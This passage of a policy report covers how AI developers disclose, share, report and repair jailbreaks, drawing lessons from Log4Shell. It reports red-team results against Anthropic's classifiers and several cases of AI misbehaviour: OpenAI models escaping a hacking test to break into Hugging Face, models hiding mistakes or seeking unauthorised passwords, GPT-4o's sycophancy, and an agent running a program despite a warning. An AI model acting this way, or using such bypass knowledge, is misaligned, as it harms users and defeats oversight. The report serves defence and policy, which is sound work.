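Large developers also have a private channel. In March 2025, all members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as particular groups of attackers, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* adds that the Forum had earlier helped notify researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

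The agreement limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the permitted uses, which include testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company that learns of a jailbreak from a rival can use it to protect its own model but not for commercial advantage. The Forum also designed the arrangement to comply with competition law, which can otherwise make companies wary of sharing information.

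Outsiders have little evidence of how well this works. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety, but it gave no figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found the details of how the agreement was used unclear, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave have since asked for public information on how much the members use it. Without revealing any technique, the Forum could publish the number of jailbreaks shared and the median time until the other members were protected.

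The Forum's membership is a bigger limitation. A warning sent only to members would not have reached the companies behind three of the eight services in the CERT Coordination Center's notice (DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral's service). The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but until that is routine, a developer with a jailbreak that works widely should also report it to the CERT Coordination Center.

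All of these arrangements depend on the finder telling somebody. In July 2026, a month after Anthropic disputed Pliny the Liberator's claims about Fable 5, Pliny spoke of having a universal jailbreak and withholding it. Withholding a technique from the public keeps it from attackers for a while. But a developer cannot train a classifier on prompts it has never seen, so unless the finder shares them with the developer, its users are safe only until somebody else finds the same technique. A developer that hears such a claim should contact the finder directly and offer terms that allow later publication, since someone with a public reputation for jailbreaks is unlikely to accept permanent silence.

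### Cloud partners and deployers

A cloud partner needs early notice because it may have to install a new classifier before its customers are protected, or switch the model off if the developer asks. It can also search its own records for signs that someone has used the technique. For the same reasons, the Open Source Security Foundation recommends telling companies that run software on their users' behalf. A developer has only a few such partners and has contracts with them, so the risk of a leak is fairly small. Because these partners often sell competing models, the developer should send the details only to their security staff.

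There are far more deployers. A message to every business that uses a popular model will reach journalists and attackers within hours, so it should contain only what the developer is willing to publish. Few deployers need the prompt. A company whose model can run commands on its servers could require an employee to approve each command until the fix is ready. A company with a simple customer service chatbot may not need to do anything.

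Deployers also need to know about a fix's side effects. The new Fable 5 classifier blocked more harmless coding requests, and a customer that didn't know about the change might have spent days looking for the fault in its own product. Anthropic could warn customers of this without describing the jailbreak. It would make sense to give a more detailed private briefing to a few deployers, such as a bank that has connected a model to its payment systems, because a jailbreak there could do much more harm.

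### Governments and China's two-day rule

A government can warn power companies and banks about a new kind of attack, compare a jailbreak with its intelligence on hackers, and test a fix without a commercial interest in the result. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so officials could test them. It also promised to send the government its threat reports before publishing them.

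The promise has no deadline and leaves Anthropic to decide which jailbreaks are significant. The company could remove most of this doubt by tying the promise to the draft severity scale, for example by notifying the government within a day of rating a jailbreak High or Critical. Officials would then get the developer's evidence about a serious jailbreak and would be less likely to hear of it first from another company's chief executive.

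Early notice to a government has dangers too, as the aftermath of Log4Shell showed. A Chinese regulation requires companies to report vulnerabilities to the government within two days of discovery, according to CyberScoop's *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board found no evidence China knew of Log4j*. Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba emailed Apache about the vulnerability on 24 November 2021. Chinese officials told the Cyber Safety Review Board that Alibaba had informed them on 13 December, three days after the first patch. News reports said the government had punished Alibaba for the delay, but the officials would not tell the Board whether this was true.

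The Board's chair, Rob Silvers, said the officials' lack of transparency had heightened its concern that China's rules would discourage people from reporting flaws to software developers. The Board also worried about the two-day rule and a ban on disclosing flaws during loosely defined "major national events". If Alibaba had met a two-day deadline, the Chinese government would have known about Log4Shell two weeks before anyone could install a patch. A government that breaks into computers to gather intelligence could use that time to exploit the flaw. The Board found no evidence that the regulations had led to early attacks using Log4Shell.

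The US National Security Agency, like the Chinese government, both defends computers and breaks into them. Anthropic quotes a US government policy under which disclosing a newly discovered flaw is in the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", so the government may still keep some flaws to itself. A jailbreak of a hosted model is less useful to spies than a software flaw, because the developer can fix the model without warning and see how people use it. Even so, a developer can reduce the risk of spies using a jailbreak by telling officials immediately what it unlocks but giving the working prompts only to the government institute that will test the fix.

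### When the law requires a report

Developers also have legal duties to report some incidents. These duties mostly concern harm that has already happened, so they seldom cover a jailbreak that nobody has exploited.

| Law | Deadline | Does it cover an unexploited jailbreak? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, unless it forms part of an incident the law lists |
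| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | From 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not as a serious incident, though the developer may have to update its risk report |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, with reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for an assessment, and a final report on a 14-day deadline | No, because the duty covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting |

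Under SB 53, a jailbreak that a researcher reports privately is not a "critical safety incident", even if it is universal. The law lists four kinds of incident. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

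The California law may also not have covered a much more dramatic event. In July 2026, two OpenAI models undergoing a hacking test got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Policy Pulse* recommended an article by the broadcaster KQED on how the models had "slipped past" the law. If lawyers can doubt whether a real break-in was reportable, a developer has little reason to think it must report an unused jailbreak.

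New York's law will apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and fines for a first violation can reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Lawmakers revised the act to bring it closer to California's, and both use the term "critical safety incident." The main difference for developers is New York's much shorter deadline.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Under the code of practice, they have two days to make a first report of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. Developers have to report a jailbreak under these rules only once it has contributed to such an event.

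The European code may still require a developer to tell regulators about a severe jailbreak by another route. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with the code, says that OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what might make that reasoning fail. For a model with dangerous skills, the reasoning depends partly on the model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak that the developer could not quickly fix would undermine that reasoning, and the developer would probably have to send the EU's AI Office an updated report.

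The Frontier Model Forum argues against requiring reports of minor events and near misses. Broad definitions could produce so many reports that regulators miss the serious ones, and short deadlines could force companies to report before they know what happened. Companies might also share fewer jailbreaks with each other if sharing one triggered a legal duty to report it. The Forum's members would have to report, so they have an interest in narrow rules, but the concern about volume is reasonable because testers can find hundreds of jailbreaks in some models.

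Despite these objections, lawmakers could impose a narrow duty to report only when the developer has confirmed a jailbreak that gives attackers a severe capability gain across many tasks. The first notice could cover only what the jailbreak unlocks and whether it still works, and a later one could explain the cause, similar to the staged reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. Less serious jailbreaks could be reported voluntarily. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study of nine cases from safety-critical industries, considers combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary reporting in this way, as well as reporting near misses.

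### Proposals for a jailbreak clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreak reports from anyone, year-round. It would check who was submitting them and rate each jailbreak on a standard scale, with help from outside specialists. It would then notify all the affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a limited embargo. After the embargo, the finder could publish and would receive a developer-funded reward. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how often each model failed and how long repairs took.

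The CERT Coordination Center, which does much of the work of deciding whom to tell about software vulnerabilities and when to publish them, has been proposed as a model for AI. The reporting system FLARE-AI can already send reports into the centre's process, but developers do not have to cooperate.

CNAS would put the government in charge instead. It proposes that CAISI (the Commerce Department's centre for testing models) and the National Security Agency meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. Their staff would reproduce each one, try variations, test it on other companies' models and rate the risk, then coordinate with the rest of the government and authorise public disclosure.

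Both proposals would create a store of working jailbreaks for the world's most capable models, and spies and criminals would want to steal it. The clearinghouse could lower the risk by deleting prompts once the developers had them. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want it to host shared data for training classifiers, and that data would probably have to include the prompts or close variations on them.

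It is also unclear which governments and developers would receive the reports. The CERT Coordination Center notified DeepSeek, a Chinese company, on the same day as OpenAI. That was sensible, because people anywhere can misuse a DeepSeek model. The people running a joint process with the National Security Agency might be unwilling to do the same, and DeepSeek might not trust the process. Sending every unrepaired jailbreak to several governments would also repeat the problem with China's two-day rule on a larger scale.

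A government official who can authorise disclosure might block a notice for good security reasons, or because it would embarrass an agency that used the model. An independent clearinghouse would have a different conflict of interest if it depended on money from the developers it graded. Publishing its criteria and statistics would make favouritism easier to spot.

CAISI may also lack the capacity for the job. In July *Policy Pulse* reported that CAISI had lost its third director in six months. The Frontier Model Forum warns more generally that requiring people to report incidents does not create the staff to deal with them. Researchers should send a jailbreak to the developer and any clearinghouse at the same time, so that the developer can start on a fix before anyone has agreed on a rating.

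The US government already has a clearinghouse for software flaws, Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) announced in July. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it with companies that take part voluntarily. It collects reports of vulnerabilities, decides which are most urgent and coordinates checking them. The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* describes Log4Shell as part of the background to the initiative, and reports that Gold Eagle will work closely with the maintainers of widely used open-source projects and accept outsiders' reports of flaws found by AI.

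The White House announcement does not mention jailbreaks, and CAISI, the agency with the most relevant expertise, is not part of Gold Eagle. Anthropic has promised to participate. For now, Gold Eagle could be useful when a jailbroken model finds a new flaw in someone else's software. The AI developer needs to know about the jailbreak. The software's maintainers also need to know about the flaw, because repairing the model would not protect their users from an attacker who had already found the flaw.

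An independent coordinator is a better choice than a government body for receiving reports and notifying companies, because finders and foreign developers are more likely to trust it. Government institutes could test the most serious jailbreaks. The CERT Coordination Center already has the contacts and experience to start coordinating, but CISA sponsors it, so this arrangement would still depend partly on government support.

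### What a public notice should contain

A notice should let readers judge the danger and decide what to do without helping them repeat the attack. It should cover:

- the affected models, versions and access routes, and the dates when the jailbreak worked
- the kind of help it unlocked, its severity rating, and who gave the rating
- whether the developer found signs of misuse, and how far back its records go
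- what the developer changed, how well the repair works, and which harmless requests it now blocks
- anything customers have to do themselves
- who found the jailbreak, and which other developers know about it.

The developer should leave the prompts and the dangerous answers out of its notices. It can describe the general type of technique if that would help other defenders and the most obvious variations no longer work. Each notice needs a permanent identifier so that customers can tell whether two companies are describing the same jailbreak.

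Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5's return met much of this standard, including by reporting how well the repair worked and its drawbacks for users. But Anthropic did not say whether its records showed anyone else using the technique. It should have been able to check, since it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days.

Developers also need a deadline for publishing. In September 2026, OpenAI set one for cases in which its models misbehave, such as by hiding mistakes or looking for passwords they have no permission to use. The company aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). More complex cases, which often involve other companies, take longer. OpenAI may issue a first notice before it finishes investigating. Employees who disagree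 with a decision not to publish can appeal to senior leadership.

The policy does not cover jailbreaks, but it would suit them fairly well. The countdown to publication would have to start when the repair was working, with a second, later deadline for the developer to publish something even if it had no repair. OpenAI's record shows why a deadline helps, since the earliest of the six incidents it disclosed in September had happened the previous October. The policy's weakness is that OpenAI decides which category a case belongs in and can delay publication for legal or security reasons. An outside body could check those decisions once a year.

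### Who should review serious cases

Developers cannot be the only ones to investigate their most serious failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board's work on Log4Shell is a useful precedent. The US Department of Homeland Security set up the Board in February 2022. The Board's first report reconstructed the Log4Shell timeline, which no single company could have done, and made 19 recommendations. Even the Chinese government answered some of the Board's questions.

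The Board had two weaknesses that a similar body for AI should avoid. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, so when BoundaryX ignored its questions about the WeChat post, it could not find out how the company had learned of the flaw. It also depended on the department that created it. In January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Board, which was then investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

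Congress could give an AI review board its own legal basis, fixed terms for its members and the power to demand records. Members should not work for the developer under review or for an agency that took part in the response. The board should also be separate from any regulator that can impose fines, so that engineers have less reason to hide mistakes. Similarly, American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA instead of to the regulator that could penalise them.

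Such a board should review only a few cases each year, for example a jailbreak that contributed to a serious attack or led a government to withdraw a model. The Fable 5 suspension would qualify even though the jailbreak caused no known harm. A board with access to the Amazon report, the government's analysis and records of the calls on 12 June could establish how dangerous the technique was and whether Anthropic refused to fix it.

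## Repairing a model that the developer hosts

A developer that hosts its own model can start repairing it the day a jailbreak is confirmed, with a crude measure in the first hours and a more precise one later. It is harder to know whether a repair that stops the reported prompt will also stop the next one an attacker tries.

### From suspending an account to withdrawing the model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's emergency measures into five kinds: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, restricting its features, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting it down. The table adds repairs to the model and its classifiers. The measures are listed roughly from fastest to slowest, except for withdrawal, which is quick but comes last because it disrupts users the most. The times are estimates informed by the few public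 cases.

| Repair | Time needed | What it covers | What it breaks | Log4Shell counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Minutes to hours | People the developer has caught using the jailbreak | Little, unless it suspends the wrong people | Blocking traffic from known attackers |
| Changing instructions or settings | Hours | Whatever the model does differently under the new instructions or limits | Some harmless answers, or heavy use of the model | Turning off lookups with a setting |
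| Updating a classifier | Hours for a stricter threshold, days to weeks for new training | The reported jailbreak and others like it | Harmless requests that resemble it | New firewall rules |
| Limiting a feature or group of users | Hours to days | Every attack that needs the feature or comes from the group | The feature for everyone, or the model for that group | Deleting the component that carried out JNDI lookups |
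| Returning to an earlier model | About a day | Faults that the newer model introduced | All the newer model's improvements | None, because the flaw was eight years old |
| Retraining the model | Weeks to months | Potentially the whole class of jailbreak | Possibly behaviour that nobody thought to test | A corrected release |
| Withdrawing the model | Hours | Everything | Everything | Disconnecting machines |

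Suspending an account does not disrupt other users, so it is a sensible first step. But the suspended user can open another account, and anyone else who has the prompt can keep using it.

Developers can also rewrite the system prompt in an evening, though the model may not follow the new instructions. *SkillSecurer* (2026) tested this kind of repair on "skills", packages of written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a job. Unsafe behaviour occurred in 13 of 30 runs before the instructions were corrected and in three afterwards. In one of the three, the new text correctly told the model to show a warning and wait for the user's agreement, but the model ran the program anyway. In the other two, the warning was in a troubleshooting section that the models never reached. Since many jailbreaks work by getting a model to disregard its instructions, new instructions are at best a stopgap.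 The Log4j settings that Apache first recommended and later withdrew were a similar stopgap.

Usage limits are a cruder setting. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that finds people using its model to run many harmful automated agents. The company restores an hourly cap on prompts for everyone except approved customers in fields such as emergency services. A cap slows an attacker who needs thousands of answers but does little to stop one who needs a single answer.

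A classifier gives the developer more control. It usually produces a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block a request. Lowering that threshold quickly blocks more dangerous requests, but also more harmless ones. Training the classifier to tell the two apart takes longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, so until August, people who asked it to explain a lab result often got an answer from a weaker model. After the launch, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, retraining it and checking the result. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the update reduced the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model. The same order suits an emergency repair, but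 the developer has to follow the broad block with a narrower one.

Switching off a feature can work better than a filter. If a jailbreak is dangerous mainly because the model can run code on the internet, removing that ability stops every version of the attack that depends on it, however the attacker words the prompt. Deleting the Log4j component that fetched code from strangers' servers gave similar protection. The developer can leave the feature on for vetted customers so that fewer people lose it.

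Withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, is the only measure certain to stop a jailbreak whose cause nobody understands. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to reserve in their contracts the right to take such steps, and to arrange fallback systems with customers beforehand so that a hospital or power company does not have to improvise.

How fast the developer must act depends on how long an attacker needs the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In the example, three months pass before the risk exceeds the developer's limit, because a novice needs a long time and a lot of help to cause a catastrophe. If an attacker could do large-scale harm in a few days, a repair that took a month would be too late. The three-month figure depends on many assumptions and would be a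 poor target for cyberattacks, where one answer may reveal a critical flaw in widely used software. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to start preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented return to an earlier model was prompted by sycophancy rather than a jailbreak. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

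*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable. Most users therefore had the faulty model for three to five days, with the changed prompt in place for the last day or two.

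The rollback was quick because the old model still existed and OpenAI knew how it behaved. Users lost any benefits of the update, which included work on memory and more recent data. A rollback is less dependable against a jailbreak, since the older model may have the same weakness. It helps most when the older model is less capable, because an attacker who jailbreaks it gains less.

The episode also shows that retraining can introduce new problems. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and released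 the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision, added a sycophancy test, and said it would block future launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

A developer that hurriedly retrains a model to stop a jailbreak takes the same kind of risk. The new model may pass every test and still behave differently in ways nobody measured, so the developer should keep the previous version ready to restore.

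### Training a classifier on a few examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tested whether a developer could block a whole family of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies against three language models, each protected by a classifier that screened users' requests. They gave the defenders one or more successful examples of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, each asking for something different, and the researchers used these as training data.

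They tested five defences on new jailbreaks of the same kind and on unseen variants. Retraining the classifier worked best. After one example of each strategy, it cut the average success rate by 99.6% on the familiar kinds and 93.6% on the unseen variants. Much of this reduction came from the imitations. When the classifier trained without them, jailbreaks still succeeded about 12% of the time across both sets, compared with about 1.3% when it trained on the full number.

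Another defence, which used less compute, had a language model write text-matching rules. It also worked well on familiar jailbreaks but did much worse on the unseen variants, as simple firewall rules had during Log4Shell.

The trained classifier refused few additional harmless requests, partly because the researchers adjusted its threshold to keep refusals near their earlier level. They also tested it on the same kind of everyday conversation it was trained on, which probably made the result look better.

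These results are two years old and come from much weaker models. The researchers fixed the unseen variants in advance, whereas a real attacker would keep changing the prompt in response to the repair. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a developer should generate many variations of a reported jailbreak before retraining. Peng and colleagues add that the method depends on noticing new jailbreaks early and is a poor choice as the only defence where one dangerous answer could do great harm.

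### How well Anthropic's classifiers held

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are based on a constitution, a set of written rules for which subjects to allow and which to block. A language model uses these rules to write thousands of example requests and answers, and the classifiers learn from them. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack a prototype protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They offered up to $15,000 for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Based on usage records, the attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417. The usual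 figure of "over 3,000 hours" is the low end of that range.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a less restrictive version that needed less computing and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the prompts succeeded against the model alone and 4.4% against the model with classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing required by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

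Anthropic then held a public trial in February 2025, in which 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a version that blocked help with chemical weapons. It held for five days, but in the last two days four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. The attackers benefited from an automatic grader that immediately showed whether an answer was good enough, and from Anthropic leaving the classifiers unchanged throughout. In normal operation, Anthropic could have watched for people who kept triggering the classifiers and retrained the classifiers on their attempts.

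Further testing found attacks that more training examples would not easily have stopped. The first classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and some jailbreaks made each look harmless on its own. Anthropic therefore built newer systems in which a classifier reads the answer together with the request. To save money, a simpler check screens every exchange first and passes only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal calculations as the model writes.

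*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four systems. It counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever one attack got answers to more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
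| First-generation design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage screening | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version also needed far less additional computing, roughly 1%.

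The comparison between the first and last rows is weaker than it looks because it depends on a single discovery. At the first system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, testers would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Anthropic also says refusals fell by 87%, but this compares the final version with the 0.38% reported in 2025. Compared with the first-generation system in the same study, refusals fell by about a third.

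A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak also does not show that none exists. Expert testers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, though they needed automated tools and much effort. Still, the evidence suggests fairly clearly that, over about a year, Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its classifiers need without making them easier to defeat, and probably made them harder to defeat.

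### Illustration: 100 attempts against a 99% block rate

Anthropic reported a block rate of over 99% for Fable 5's repaired classifier, but an attacker who tries repeatedly may still get through.

Suppose a classifier blocks each attempt with a probability of 99%, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it blocks all 100 of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

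1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts are not independent, because a classifier tends to give similar results on similar text. The classifier's 1% of failures may come from a few prompts that nearly always work. Someone who repeats a prompt that the classifier blocks could fail 100 times in a row. But attackers learn from failed attempts and change what they try, which raises their chances, and once a prompt works they can use it again. The true figure could be well below 63% or well above it.

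Monitoring lowers the attacker's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer suspends an account at its fifth blocked request, the attacker has, by the same arithmetic, a 4.9% chance of succeeding before losing the account. They would need about 20 accounts to make 100 attempts, so suspension is much more useful when accounts are hard to obtain, for example because the developer checks identities or payment details.

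The attacker may also need more than one answer. A project that depends on eight separate pieces of dangerous advice would take about 800 attempts on average if each attempt had a 1% chance of success. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works for every question, so it deserves a faster response than its success rate on a single question would justify.

### Why blocking the reported case may leave the class open

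Log4j's first patch stopped the reported attack but left a similar one open, so a second patch removed the message-lookup code altogether. Training a classifier to recognise one jailbreak prompt is much like the first patch, since similar prompts may still work, but the developer has no equivalent code to remove.

Software repairs fail in this way more often than the comparison with AI models might suggest. In *P2Patch* (2026), an AI agent attacked software patches that had already blocked the exploit they were written to stop, and it found a way around the patch in about two out of five runs. A test that only replayed the original exploit would have passed all 41 of the defective patches. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), an attacker and a defender took turns over the same software. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. The rounds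 came from continuing contests, so they aren't 117 separate trials, but they show that a first repair can fare poorly against a persistent attacker.

In at least one round of Log4j patching, the attacker read the patch before bypassing it. To learn how a hosted classifier works, however, attackers have to send it requests, which the developer can record.

To block the whole class of jailbreaks, the developer has to work out why the reported one succeeded. If the classifier was not trained on that style of request, adding more examples may be enough. If it did not receive the information it needed, as with Anthropic's first design, the developer has to rebuild it. If the model is doing something too dangerous to leave to a filter, switching off the feature is safer than either fix. Until the developer knows the cause, it should describe the repair as covering only the reported technique.

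### Testing the repair

As a first test, the developer should rerun the reported jailbreak many times on the live service, through the website, the programming interface and any cloud partner. Sharma and colleagues learned why this matters when one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) reach the participant afterwards. Testing the classifier by itself would have missed the error.

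The developer then tests the repair on variants that were not used to train it. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to do this that also checks for excessive blocking. It contains 400 cases in which one of eight open-weight models gave a harmful answer. Each case comes with 19 generated harmful variations, including paraphrases, translations and misspellings, and ten generated harmless requests that share the original's structure or its alarming words. A good repair makes the model refuse the harmful requests and keep answering the harmless ones.

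The researchers tried four repair methods on four small models. All four methods use steering, which means altering a model's internal calculations as it runs. The crudest method raised the share of harmful requests that Google's Gemma 3 4B refused from 18% to 87%. But it also cut the share of harmless requests the model answered from 99% to 28%, which a test using only harmful requests would have missed.

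General tests of ability can miss this damage. Another method lowered the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a broad knowledge exam by only 0.07 percentage points, but the share of neighbouring harmless requests the model answered fell from 97% to 71%. The trade-off varied a lot. One method got a small Qwen model to refuse 92.5% of harmful requests and still answer 94% of the harmless ones, though its exam score fell by nearly five points. These were small models, and steering is different from adding a classifier, so the percentages are weak evidence about a system like Fable 5. Developers could still use the same test of neighbouring harmless requests on any model.

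The developer should also check the automatic judge that marks the answers. The judge in PatchBench agreed with a majority of human reviewers 92.6% of the time, which is good enough to compare methods, but it could miss a rare, serious failure, so a person should read the answers to the most dangerous questions.

### Illustration: wrongly blocking 0.5% of harmless requests

A small percentage can affect a lot of people. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day, and a repair wrongly blocks an additional 0.5% of them. That is

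10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 requests a day.

If the service also received 1,000 dangerous requests and the classifier caught 990 of them, blocked harmless requests would still outnumber blocked dangerous ones by about 50 to 1. That ratio is a good reason not to suspend anyone automatically over a single blocked request.

Wrongful blocks from a new cybersecurity classifier would also fall mostly on programmers and security staff, who could find the model almost unusable even if the average rate across all users barely rises. Cunningham and colleagues noticed that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did. A developer should therefore measure wrongful blocks separately for people whose work most resembles the forbidden activity. It can also run a new classifier on real traffic first without blocking anything, and record what would have been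 blocked, as Anthropic did for a month before reporting its 0.05% figure. There may be no time for this in an emergency, but sending blocked requests to a weaker model at least gives users some answer.

### Old jailbreaks and outside testers

A repair can also bring back an old problem. Retraining may weaken a refusal that an earlier repair had strengthened, and a rollback may restore a jailbreak that the developer had already fixed. The developer should therefore rerun every confirmed jailbreak against each new model, classifier and system prompt. Canesse and colleagues raise a related concern about repairs that accumulate. Each may block only a few harmless requests, but nobody yet has a good measure of the combined effect of dozens.

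Outside testers should attack the repair last, once the developer believes it is finished. They have less reason than its engineers to go easy on it, and they may try things the engineers did not consider. They find more when they have more access than an ordinary user. OpenAI let the UK's AI Security Institute test unreleased versions of its biological safeguards, use models with some protections removed, and read the reasoning of the internal systems that monitor for misuse. It also turned off individual safeguards so that the testers could examine the others one at a time. Such a test reveals weaknesses in a layer that looks strong only because another layer stops most attacks first.

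An urgent repair does not have to wait for all of this. The developer can put a broad stopgap in place within hours, test a better repair behind it, and remove the stopgap only after outside testers have had a fair chance to break that repair. If they break it, the stopgap still protects users while the engineers try again.

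## Reaching copies that other people hold

A developer that hosts its model can repair it for every user by changing what runs on its own servers. When other people hold copies, an update repairs only the copies whose holders install it. Nearly everyone wanted the fix for Log4Shell, but four years after Apache released it, about one in eight downloads of Log4j was still a vulnerable version. Some people who hold copies of an AI model will not want the repair at all.

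### How deep inside other software Log4j sat

Programmers assemble most Java software from ready-made packages, which depend on other packages in turn. Google (2021) surveyed Maven Central, the main public store of Java packages, a week after the flaw became public. In more than 80% of the affected packages, Log4j was more than one level down in the chain of dependencies. In most it was five levels down, and in some it was nine. Programmers who used those packages had never chosen Log4j and may not have known they had it.

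Google first counted more than 35,000 affected packages, but that included packages that used only a harmless part of Log4j. The corrected count was over 17,000, or about 4% of the store. That is still far more than the median flaw reported in the store, which affects less than 0.1% of packages. The depth figures predate the correction, so they are only a rough guide.

A fix usually travels up a chain of dependencies one package at a time. The maintainer of the deepest package adopts the new Log4j and publishes a release, then the maintainer of the next package up adopts that release, and so on. Java packages tend to name an exact version of each dependency and keep using it until someone edits the number. JavaScript programmers more often name a range of acceptable versions, so their next build picks up a fix automatically, though Google pointed out that it can pick up a new fault the same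 way. After earlier critical flaws in Java packages, maintainers had fixed only 48% of the affected packages, and Google expected the Log4j repairs to take years.

### What a software inventory can find

Apache had no list of users, and common scanning tools often missed Log4j inside other products. Many customers therefore had to ask each of their suppliers whether its products contained Log4j. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some still worried after a supplier reported a fix, because the fixed product might depend on another that nobody had updated.

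A software bill of materials (SBOM) is meant to solve this problem. It lists the components of a piece of software, so an owner can search it for the name of a flawed component. The Board spoke to groups representing organisations that already used SBOMs, and none reported having found Log4j that way. Suppliers described components differently and sometimes left out the version, which made it hard to match the lists against known flaws automatically.

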